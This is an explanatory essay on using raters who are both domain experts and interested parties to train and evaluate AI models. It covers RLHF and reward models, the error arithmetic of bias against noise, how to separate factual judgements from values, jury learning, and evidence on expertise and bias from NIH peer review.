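# Using feedback from raters who are both domain experts and interested parties

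## What interested experts are and how their ratings enter AI training

Companies that build AI systems train and test them partly on human judgements. A rater is a person who supplies these judgements, for example by choosing the better of two answers or deciding whether a draft contract meets a professional standard. A stake is anything the rater gains or loses from the result, such as pay, a job, a reputation, the standing of their own work or the success of a cause they support. An interested expert has both specialist knowledge of the subject and a stake in the result, like a tax lawyer grading a system that its developer hopes will do tax law. A disinterested rater, expert or not, has no identified stake. In many specialised fields, most of the people who can judge the work well also make their living from it, so developers who use expert raters are usually using interested ones.

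### From a judgement to a training signal

The best-known way to train a model on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

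Raters usually give their preferences as pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer. The preferred output may still be incorrect, because the rater only judges it against the other output. Even when raters record how strongly they prefer it, developers often keep only the choice for training.

The reward model turns those choices into scores. In the most common version, which takes its name from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores r:

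P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 50 percent if their scores are equal and about 73 percent if the first scores 1 point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the raters, who don't read these answers and often never saw the questions. The learning algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

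A small leaning in raters' choices carries through training. Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good medical answers in which only one answer tells the reader to consult a doctor, and they choose that answer 60 percent of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the answer with the referral higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the last step of training then pushes the language model to add referrals wherever it can. Careless clicking does less damage because it moves the choices towards fifty-fifty, which narrows the gaps between scores but does not by itself score the worse answer higher.

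For InstructGPT, an early and much-copied example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The team trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method had fitted the model to the stated preferences of one group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors who supplied the training data also did most of the grading, so they were partly judging outputs trained to match their own preferences. As a check, the team brought in raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This rules out tastes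 peculiar to the original contractors as the explanation, but it would not detect a bias that the new raters shared with them.

### Rubrics, benchmarks and release decisions

Many professional ratings now reach a model through a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. In one example that Lambert reprints, the prompt is a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles (informative, engaging language). A language model checks each answer against the criteria, and the result becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the technique, describes work that used expert-written rubrics instead of automatic checks to train models with 4 to 235 billion parameters.

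An expert who writes a rubric criterion has more influence than one who compares pairs of answers, because the criterion affects every answer graded with it, while each comparison is one data point among thousands. That influence is undiluted unless the developer arranges for a second opinion. Experts are not always needed to write rubrics, though. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), rubrics that a model wrote for itself did about as well as physicians' rubrics on two of the three models tested.

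Ratings are also used to measure how well models perform. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, some by people and some by AI models, on 220 tasks across 44 occupations. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. A developer can also use such ratings to decide whether to release a finished model. If a company will not release a medical assistant until physicians pass a set share of its answers, each physician has some influence over the release.

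### Why developers hire professionals

A computer can test whether code runs and prints the right output, so a model can learn programming by trial and error without a person checking its work. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes such work good, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

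Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits such people for AI developers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, put its network at more than five million experts in November 2026 and argued that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. He sells that knowledge, so the forecast deserves some caution, but Mercor already spends heavily on experts. In January the company said it paid its contractors about $2 million a day, as Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*. By August it had 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour by October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

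Developers pay experts even though a preference judgement costs less than a cent from a language model and from one dollar to more than ten from a human. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is the reverse, helps to explain why. The rule seems safer for a varied crowd than for a panel from a single profession, whose members had similar training and may have similar fears about the product. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

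### What raters stand to gain or lose

Lawyers paid by the hour collect the same $400 whichever answer they choose, so the fee alone gives them no stake in the result. Raters do have a stake if their future work depends on their choice, as it may for many contractors. A screenwriter whose account appeared on Longreads worked on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and each ended without warning. She wrote rubrics and waited in video calls for a reviewer to go over her tasks. A rater in that position has some reason to give the answer the reviewer seems to expect.

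A rater's work can give them conflicting interests. Katya, a content marketer whom 凤凰网 identifies only by a pseudonym, lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a Mercor contract writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for a chatbot. A better chatbot left her worse off as a marketer, but as a contractor saving for the deposit on a flat, she needed the client to be happy and the project to continue. She also enjoyed the work, which the client cancelled within days. We can't tell from her interests alone whether her ratings would be biased, or in which direction.

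The clearest case of a financial interest is a company rather than a contractor. Mercor publishes an index of how well AI models do professional work in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, using tasks and rubrics that its experts help to write. In the early results that Angelo reported, the best model scored 64.2 percent, below the index's standard for unsupervised use. Mercor sells expert data, so it benefits financially from a finding that models still need experts. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the index, though it is not evidence that the scores were wrong.

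Experts can have a stake in ratings through their own work, their reputation or a cause they support. OpenAI staff had their own work at stake in GDPval, a test they designed that ranked OpenAI's models against those of its rivals. They left the grading to outside professionals, and a competitor's model came first. A stake in one's reputation is harder to see in a contract. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) describes an invitation to grade models' reasoning for Mercor. Horgan is a science writer who publicly calls himself an AI hater, so a string of high marks from him would be awkward to explain to his readers. An expert with a cause might be, for example, a campaigner against factory farming who rates chatbot answers about egg production. She may know more about hen housing than anyone else on the panel, and she wants readers to come away with a particular view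 of it.

Any of these people might distort a rating, through deliberate misreporting or sincere bias. A lawyer may think the AI system's brief is the better one but mark it down to slow the arrival of a competitor. Or she may really find it worse, because twenty years of practice have taught her to value the features that her own briefs happen to have. The developer receives the same mark in both cases, but the remedies differ. Payments and voting rules that make honesty a rater's best strategy can work on the first lawyer but not the second, who is already being honest. A rater who knows she has a stake may do either of these things or neither. One Mercor contractor joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job someday, and she may still have rated every video fairly.

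### How noise and bias add up

Ratings contain two kinds of error, noise and bias. Noise varies at random from one rating to the next, for example because a rater is tired, misreads a line, or is in a generous mood. Bias shifts a rater's scores in one direction. Hiring more raters and averaging their scores reduces noise and partly cancels biases that differ from rater to rater, but it doesn't cancel a bias that many raters share because they have the same stake.

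To put this in numbers, let q be the true quality of an output. Each of n raters reports q + b + e, where b is the shared bias and e is that rater's noise, with mean zero and variance σ². The average of the panel misses q by b plus the average noise. Square that and take its expected value. The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero, and the variance of an average of n independent errors is σ²/n, which leaves

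mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

More raters shrink the second term and never touch the first.

Suppose experts have a bias of 1 point on the rating scale and a noise standard deviation of 1 point, while outsiders have no bias but a noise standard deviation of 2 points. These numbers are invented, but research on grant review at the US National Institutes of Health has estimated real equivalents.

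| Raters on each panel | Error of experts (1 + 1/n) | Error of outsiders (4/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

One expert is twice as good as one outsider by this measure. The panels tie at three raters each, and outsiders do better when both panels are larger. Four outsiders match the best that any number of these experts could do. In general, the panels tie when n, the number of raters on each, equals the difference between the two noise variances divided by b², which here is (4 − 1)/1 = 3. Halving the experts' bias moves the tie to twelve raters each, and doubling it makes even a single outsider better than a single expert.

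Large evaluations belong in the lower rows of this table. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine per task. If those were independent, the standard deviation of a model's win rate would be only about 1.1 percentage points. The true figure is somewhat higher, since graders of the same task probably share some errors. If the graders as a group had taken five points off anything that looked machine-made, the result would still be off by the full five points. Checking agreement between graders would not have exposed this bias, because graders who share a bias agree more.

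The example rests on assumptions that can fail in practice, and most of the likely failures favour the experts. It assumes that raters' errors are independent, but outsiders who cannot follow the substance may all be swayed by the same confident tone. If their errors on an output have a correlation of just 0.25, their mean squared error becomes 1 + 3/n, which is worse than the experts' 1 + 1/n at every panel size. The example also assumes that outsiders are unbiased, but Lambert lists long answers, certain formatting habits and flattery among the things that skew human preferences. If these give the outsiders a shared bias of 1, their error is again higher than the experts' at every panel size. The assumption of equal panel sizes, by contrast, favours the experts. If one expert costs as much as four outsiders, the same money buys either one expert with an error of 2 or four outsiders with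 an error of 1, so the outsiders do better even on the smallest budget.

The formula also requires q to exist. If raters disagree about what a good answer should do, rather than how well a given answer does it, b has no fixed value to measure.

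## Deciding whether a stake is a bias to remove or a view to count

Some ratings are estimates of a fact. A dermatologist who marks an AI system's diagnosis as correct is making a claim about the patient's skin that a biopsy could disprove, regardless of what she hoped to find. Her stake in the result is only a threat to accuracy. Other ratings are reports of a preference or a harm. If a wheelchair user says that an answer is condescending to people like him, his reaction is part of what the developer wanted to know, and excluding him because he is affected would discard that information.

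In the error formula, which raters count as biased depends on the choice of q. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the toxicity of social media comments on a ten-point scale. On comments the researchers had classed as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, the disabled raters averaged 7.07 and the non-disabled raters 6.01. The non-disabled raters are biased downwards by about one point if q is how toxic disabled people find such comments, and the disabled raters are biased upwards by the same amount if q is how toxic non-disabled people find them.

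The two groups rated 25 harmless comments almost the same, at 2.55 and 2.44, so disabled raters were not harsher about everything. The size of the gap on the ableist comments is less certain, because the researchers found many of them by searching for posts that disabled people had already complained about.

Raters whose views deserve to count may still rate dishonestly. A campaigner who wants a platform to delete more comments could rate every one a ten for harm. Mixing in harmless comments would expose that, but not subtler exaggeration. Some raters also care about a harm without suffering it themselves, as a campaigner against factory farming does. Others can check what she knows about how hens are housed, but her view of how much their suffering should matter counts no more than any other citizen's.

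### How far beliefs and identities change ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts: five hostile to Black people, five in African American English and five containing swearing. Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less racist (a correlation of −0.57), so those scores alone account for about a third of the variation between raters in their average ratings of those posts. Race mattered less, with Black raters putting the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts at 3.85 out of 5 and white raters at 3.59. The two groups did not differ detectably on the posts in African American English. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

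Recruiting raters by race would therefore have been a crude way to change these labels. But few developers would say that racist beliefs entitle someone to a say in whether a post is racist, so having a different outlook is not enough to make a rater's view count. The developer has to say why a group's view belongs in the measurement, and being the target of the post is a much better reason than disagreeing with other raters. Averaging everyone's ratings does not avoid the choice of whose views to count. Scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with fewer (0.17), although the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

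*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how members of eight groups and outsiders judged harm in 6,822 posts, with 828 raters in total. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But they tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people, so no single correction to their scores would fix both errors.

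The team treats the members' labels as the correct ones. That is reasonable because the team asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets, and outsiders can only guess at that. But each post had just three raters from the group. If 30 percent of a group find a post toxic, two panels of three from that group, each deciding by majority, will disagree about a third of the time. Some of the 27.5 percent is probably such noise.

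Identity also explains less over a broad range of material. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts for harmfulness. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent of the variance in ratings, or 7 percent when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent. This is compatible with the much larger figure from Sap and colleagues, which covers only differences between raters on one contentious kind of post. A developer with a limited budget should probably keep special recruitment for similarly contentious topics. A gap between groups also need not come from a stake. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores, and the pattern did not depend on images that showed women.

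Affected people also disagree among themselves. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) generated 345,000 pieces of advice from six models and found that the models were more likely to recommend skipping parties, confrontations, new experiences and dates when told that the user was autistic. Some of the 11 autistic people they interviewed found this affirming, and others found it infantilising. Reporting only a panel's average would hide this split, and a single spokesperson might not know about it.

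Jang and colleagues, in *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), let 11 autistic people put their own workplace problems to a chatbot and to a disguised human. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who specialises in autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The participants are the authority on which adviser they liked, but whether the advice would help them at work is partly a matter of fact. The coach has relevant experience for judging that, but may also see the chatbot as a competitor.

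### Jury learning

Most systems settle disagreements among raters by majority or average, which gives the decision to the largest group of raters. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets the user choose whose judgements the model should imitate. The model learns from a dataset that records who gave each label, and predicts how each of those raters would score a new comment. The user specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each and takes the median of those averages.

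Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is at least 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If six jurors would give it 1.5 and six would give it 0.4, the average is 0.95 and the comment stays up. Replacing one lenient juror with a strict one raises the average to 1.04, so the comment comes down. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much a decision depends on who is on the jury.

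Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original dataset and reversed 13.6 percent of a standard classifier's decisions on average. In predicting individual raters' scores, the standard classifier was off by 0.90 points, a version given only raters' groups by 0.81 and the full system by 0.61. Most of the improvement came from information about the individual, so a label such as "woman" or "conservative" only partly predicts how a juror would score a comment. The jury's verdict on a new comment is also a prediction of what people like the jurors would have said, because no juror reads it.

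This control over who the raters are suits questions of harm and taste, where someone has to choose whose reactions count. On a question of fact it could be disastrous, because a drug company could get the answer it wanted by choosing which twelve cardiologists to ask.

### Advocates as raters

Campaign groups already grade AI systems and publish the results. Seven Christian scholars edited the rubrics for The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* and graded seven models on seven questions. A score of 65 meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, an early statement of Christian belief, and 80 meant agreement with the organisation's own founding documents and other Protestant creeds. The scholars' faith is no obstacle to judging whether an answer states the creed correctly, since an atheist who knew the creed should give the same mark. But the questions ranged from "Was Jesus a Real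 Person?", which is a matter for historians, to "Why Does God Allow Suffering?", and the overall score combines them.

Models that presented several religions' views side by side did worse than those that answered from within Christianity. This reflects a disagreement about how an assistant should answer a user whose faith it doesn't know, which expertise in the New Testament does not settle. The Gospel Coalition also concluded that companies had deliberately inserted the near-identical openings it saw in many answers. Theologians have no special knowledge of whether companies did this, and language models repeat stock phrases without anyone scripting them.

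The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, used human and AI raters to grade six models on more than 25,000 chats. Its report, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), offers the results to companies, schools and policymakers. Responses on some topics, such as Holocaust denial, can be graded mainly against established facts. Others depend on where hostility to Zionism becomes prejudice against Jews, which people dispute, including Jews themselves. ADL drew that boundary itself, and models generally did worse on its "anti-Zionist" category than on older anti-Jewish tropes. The lower scores could mean that the models miss more prejudice there, or that their answers reflect a different boundary. Because the report gives separate results for each category, a reader who rejects one definition can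 still use the rest. For an earlier test of 34,400 responses, ADL worked with Builders for Tomorrow, which opposes "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies", a wider political aim than measuring antisemitism.

Bringing in advocates with different loyalties is a partial check, and formal methods go further by rewarding agreement across opposed camps. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), researchers from Baptist, Catholic, Jewish and Latter-day Saint universities tested 14 models. They compared how the models guided users who were considering different faiths, and nearly all the models leaned towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses. Researchers can make that comparison without deciding which faith is true. But the partners all want religion to have a larger place in AI answers, and their main finding was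 that models leave it out. They also surveyed 1,125 Americans, most of whom expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. The survey is good evidence of what people expect, but it doesn't determine how much religion an answer should contain.

### Whether fact and value can be separated

Nobody can completely separate a rater's factual judgments from their values. Words such as "effective" and "safe" describe and evaluate at once. A therapist and an autistic adult might accept all the data from a trial and still disagree about whether the therapy worked, because only one of them thinks more eye contact is an improvement. How much evidence it takes to call a treatment safe also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

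This is a good objection to asking raters whether a therapy works, but a weaker one to asking how much eye contact and distress changed after a year. A practical test is whether two people who want opposite answers would accept the same evidence as settling the question. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and that choice involves values, but it is one decision that others can see and dispute. When raters are asked only whether a therapy works, each makes that choice privately on every item. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, another sends him to a doctor, and a third reassures him. Raters who prioritise accuracy, referral or calm will choose differently, and a pairwise comparison does not record why.

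In an invented example, a parent asks whether her autistic four-year-old should join a programme that rewards children for making eye contact. The assistant replies that the programme works for most children, helps them behave normally and should start as early as possible. The programme's owner rates this answer 5 out of 5, and an autistic campaigner rates it 1. The average of 3 is useless to the developer.

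The factual question is what controlled trials found about eye contact, speech and distress, and in how many children. People who can appraise trials should answer it, preferably people who neither sell the programme nor campaign against it. If there are too few such people, the developer can restrict what interested experts decide, as some regulators restrict the votes of panel members with conflicts of interest. Autistic adults who went through such programmes may know of harms that no trial measured. The appraisers should investigate their reports as evidence rather than count them as votes.

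Whether "behave normally" demeans autistic people is a question about harm, and autistic people should answer it. The developer needs a varied sample of them and should keep the spread of their answers as well as the average. Some of the people most affected, including the child, cannot fill in a form. A parent can describe how her child reacts to the phrase, but the developer should record her own feelings about it separately.

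Raters often make both kinds of claim in one sentence. Phutane and colleagues showed raters the comment "Autism is so over-diagnosed these days", and one disabled participant replied that diagnoses have risen because more people now seek help. That participant is an authority on how insulting the comment is, but epidemiologists have to establish why diagnoses have risen.

The remaining policy question is whether the assistant should recommend the programme, describe it among other options or refer the parent to a clinician. Even if the trials show more eye contact and most autistic raters find the answer demeaning, it could still be right to tell the parent that the programme exists. The developer should decide this within legal limits after hearing from autistic people, parents and clinicians, and should take responsibility for the decision.

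### Who makes the split

Whoever writes the questions can have more influence than any rater. The programme's owner could class children's distress as a preference and leave it out of the factual question. A campaign group could class an unwelcome trial result as a harm, so that only its members get to judge it. Either could also define the affected group to suit itself, such as by counting parents but not autistic adults.

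Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who must also weigh conflicting principles. The comparison fits the question-writer even better. Courts develop precedents gradually and can review and correct them, whereas a choice made in training can spread at once to millions of conversations. A developer could adopt some of the courts' restraints by publishing the split and its reasons before anyone sees the outputs, and by letting the people likely to lose from it object to the wording. Someone without a stake should rule on those objections.

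Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish the make-up of their juries for similar reasons. They compare the resulting arguments to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that a juror was removed on impermissible grounds. They also warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position of its own and to escape blame for what it removes. A developer can at least test how much its split of questions between rater groups matters by reassigning a disputed question and running the evaluation again. If moving "is this distressing?" from clinicians to autistic raters turns a pass into a fail, the developer should publish both results and defend its choice between them.

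## Estimating what expertise adds and what bias costs: evidence from peer review

On a question of fact, an interested expert is worth using if their knowledge improves the verdict more than their bias harms it. Research funders have faced this trade-off for decades. The scientists who best understand a grant application tend to work in the applicant's area, so they may want that area to get more money or see the applicant as a rival. Funders also keep records, so researchers can check years later what became of the work.

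Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, used such records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, to measure expertise and bias in the same decisions. Li found that reviewers know more about projects in their own area and are also more biased about them, and that the knowledge improves decisions at least as much as the bias harms them. Some figures changed before publication, but the published version, Li (2017), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, reached the same conclusion.

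### Comparing applicants with equally many close reviewers

An NIH committee has about 17 permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and about 12 temporary members, who come for a particular meeting. Up to three of them read and score each application. The committee rejects the weakest third to half without discussion and votes on the rest. NIH then funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

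Li studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted a committee member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years, which is a loose tie. NIH already excludes an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so she measured the bias that remained after the rules had removed the closest ties.

Good scientists are cited more by everyone, including committee members, so anyone making a simple comparison would mistake merit for favouritism. In the raw data, an applicant's chance of funding was 3.3 percentage points higher for each permanent member who had cited them, and the average chance was 21.4 percent. After Li controlled for applicants' publications and past grants, the difference fell to 1.5 points.

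She then compared applicants in the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. Suppose two permanent members have cited Ana and two temporary members have cited Ben. The two applicants seem equally well regarded, but Ana's readers have more influence, because a permanent member usually gives the first assessment of eight to ten applications and a temporary member of only one or two. If applicants like Ana do better than applicants like Ben, the likeliest reason is that people close to their work had more say. The gap in this comparison was 0.7 points, or 3.1 percent of the average chance, about a fifth of the raw figure.

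The comparison works only if permanent and temporary members are similar scientists. They had similar publication records, and 41 percent of temporary members later became permanent. The applicants they had cited were similar too, though not perfectly. In the published version, applications with one permanent citing member later earned 11.4 citations on average, and those with one temporary citing member earned 10.3. That difference could easily be chance, but it was clearer among the most cited applications, so a little of the 0.7 points may still reflect merit. As a check, Li followed the same applicants through meetings where different numbers of members had cited them. Each extra citing member, permanent or temporary, raised the chance of funding by about 0.6 points.

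### Separating bias from expertise

Even a clean estimate of 0.7 points would not be a measure of bias. A committee that funds only what it feels sure about will fund more work from areas it understands, without favouring anyone. To separate the two, Li used the fact that favouritism should help good and bad applications alike, while knowledge should help the good ones and hurt the bad ones. Leaving out the constant, her regression, which she derived from an economic model of advisers whose aims differ from the committee's, has this form:

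chance of funding = a·P + c·(R × Q) + d·Q + e·T + controls

P is the number of permanent members who had cited the applicant, and T is the total number of members who had cited the applicant. R is 1 if at least one permanent member had cited the applicant and 0 otherwise. Q is the quality of the application, measured by later citations. The controls cover the applicant's record and the particular meeting.

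The coefficient a is the boost in the chance of funding that comes with having a permanent member close to the work, whatever the application's quality, and Li interprets it as bias. The coefficient d is how steeply the chance of funding rises with quality when no permanent member is close to the work. The coefficient c is how much steeper that rise is when a permanent member is close, and Li interprets it as expertise.

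| Change in the chance of funding, in percentage points | 2013 draft | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| One more permanent member had cited the applicant (bias) | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 100 more later citations, where one temporary member had cited the applicant | 0.67 | 1.31 |
| 100 more later citations, where one permanent member had | 1.09 | 3.07 |

Committees responded more to quality when a permanent member knew the area, about 60 percent more in the draft and more than twice as much in the published version. The quality rows in the two versions are not directly comparable, because the published version counts far fewer papers towards each application, which makes 100 citations a much bigger difference there.

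The draft's conclusion attributes the whole 3.1 percent to bias, but the coefficient for bias in its table comes to 2.3 percent of the average chance. The draft also gives two figures, 2.02 and 0.67 points, for the effect of raising quality by one standard deviation. The table supports 2.02, because one standard deviation is 302 citations and 0.67 is the effect of 100.

Relative to quality, bias looks larger in the published version than in the draft. In the draft, one close permanent member helped an applicant as much as about 73 extra citations, or a quarter of a standard deviation. In the published version, the equivalent is about 52 citations, but that is a whole standard deviation on the stricter count.

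The published version also sorts applications into quarters by quality, after allowing for the applicant's record. In the best quarter, a close permanent member raised the chance of funding by 1 to 2 percentage points in most versions of the analysis. In the worst quarter, a close permanent member had no detectable effect. This may be because favouritism raises a weak application's chance of funding while better-informed rejection lowers it, and the two roughly cancel.

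Li then simulated what NIH would have funded if permanent members' closeness had brought neither bias nor expertise, keeping the number of grants at each meeting the same. About 2,500 applications gained or lost funding, and the new set of funded projects had 3.1 percent fewer citations and 2.7 percent fewer publications (2.3 and 3.3 percent in the draft). This loss is small, but a ban on close reviewers could have a different net effect. The simulation kept temporary members who knew the area, so a ban would remove more knowledge and more bias.

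Which committee reviewed an application mattered more than closeness. In the draft, raising an application's quality by one standard deviation raised its chance of funding by 6.3 percent at the median committee and by 13.3 percent at the 75th-percentile committee. In roughly the bottom quarter of committees, better applications did slightly worse. Removing the influence of close permanent members lowered the median effect from 6.3 to 4.7 percent. A developer might therefore gain more from identifying experts who judge well than from deciding whether to admit interested ones.

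None of these figures count the people whom bias may discourage from ever applying, because those people don't appear in a dataset of applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) quotes Li, who worries that a student from a minority or a rural university may look at a "clubby" field and never enter it.

### Are later citations a fair measure of quality?

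To tell whether the committees had rejected the right applications, Li needed a measure of quality for rejected applications as well as funded ones. The large NIH grants she studied require so much preliminary work that, as she told Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, the research is usually advanced enough to publish "even when people don't get funded", and applicants often do publish it. Li therefore searched for papers by each applicant that appeared within a year of the review and shared words with the application's title, and she counted the citations those papers later received.

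A grant pays for more research, which brings more citations, so any funded project could look like a good choice. Li used NIH's budget rules to test for this. Institutes within NIH have different funding cut-offs, so when two applications get the same score at the same meeting, one may be funded and the other not. If grants produced the citations, the funded applications should have received more of them, but they did not. The results were also nearly the same when Li counted only papers from the year before the review, which the grant can't have paid for.

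Word-matching misses many real matches, however. In the published version, only 13,179 of the 93,558 applications had any citations by this measure. A scientist who wrote "mice" in the application and "mouse" in the paper lost a match. Most such misses are probably random, so they weaken the measured link between quality and funding but should not make it look stronger when a permanent member is close. The pattern was broadly similar with looser matching rules, though less regular.

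A bias that a whole field shares is harder to deal with. If toxicologists overrate toxicology, they will fund it on committees and cite it in their papers, and the citations will make their favouritism look like good judgement. Li's comparison partly protects the estimate of what extra influence does, since permanent and temporary members come from the same fields and any inflation should affect both sets of applicants. But it doesn't establish that the projects with more citations were better for patients.

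Li found that citations predicted close reviewers' decisions better than other reviewers' decisions. This is evidence against another explanation for the apparent bias, which is that close reviewers know about merits that citations miss and so back good work that few people cite. If that were the explanation, citations should predict close reviewers' decisions less well.

Citations are a reasonable measure for this purpose, mainly because they come later and from thousands of scientists who were not on the committee. Someone who thinks medical research should be judged by the treatments it produces has less reason to accept citations as the measure.

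### When closeness makes reviewers harsher

Li's reviewers favoured work near their own, but Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. In their experiment, 142 researchers at an American medical school each rated 15 short proposals on endocrine-related disease, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 ratings. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remains after removing each proposal's and evaluator's average.

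Boudreau and colleagues think specialists score proposals harshly because they see more of the faults. They considered whether specialists were marking down competitors out of self-interest, but judged that explanation inconsistent with the rest of their data. The evaluators whose expertise was closest to the proposals also seemed to rank them more meaningfully than larger groups of less expert evaluators did, particularly near the top.

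Hiding the applicants' names can't be the whole explanation for the difference from NIH, where reviewers know whose work they are reading. Gallo (2016) reported that more expert reviewers of funding applications also tended to be harsher, and that the seniority of applicant and reviewer mattered too. The study Gallo's team later published covered 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, by reviewers who knew the applicants' names and rated their own expertise.

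A better explanation is probably that the studies measured different kinds of closeness. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant, which usually means they had found the work useful. Boudreau and Gallo measured knowledge of the subject, and a reviewer can know a subject well and dislike what most people in it are doing. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it matters for AI evaluation because tax lawyers who mark a model's tax advice lower than other people do may be protecting their jobs, or may just be noticing the mistakes.

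When the same people judge every proposal, uniform harshness doesn't change the ranking because it lowers every score equally. But when specialists judge some proposals and outsiders judge others, the harsher group's proposals rank lower than they should. In a simulation by Boudreau and colleagues, using only the closest evaluators' scores moved proposals by an average of more than 30 places out of 150.

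Experts can also be too generous. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. The study used language models to measure how similar each proposal was to the evaluator's publications, and followed funded projects for at least five years. Only scores from evaluators who knew the specific subject predicted a project's later success. Evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over decisions, but their scores did not predict success any better.

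Subject experts' low scores were generally accurate, while their high scores were often far too high. Franzoni and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were promoting their own area or sincerely overrated its importance. Outcomes exist only for funded projects, so a proposal that an expert marked down appears in these data only if the foundation funded it anyway, perhaps because other evaluators liked it. The team corrected for this statistically, but the correction is valid only if an evaluator's workload affects which projects get funded and not how they turn out. Experts' low scores may still deserve more trust than their high scores, but this selection problem weakens the evidence for that.

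Li's reviewers had only loose ties to the applicants. Evidence on stronger ties comes from Spain, which for some years chose the members of its national academic promotion committees by lottery, so chance determined whether a candidate had a connection on the committee. Zinovyeva and Bagues used this lottery in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015) and found that candidates with a connection did much better. The advantage seemed to come from better information about the candidate when the tie was weak, but at least part of it was bias when the evaluator was an adviser or co-author.

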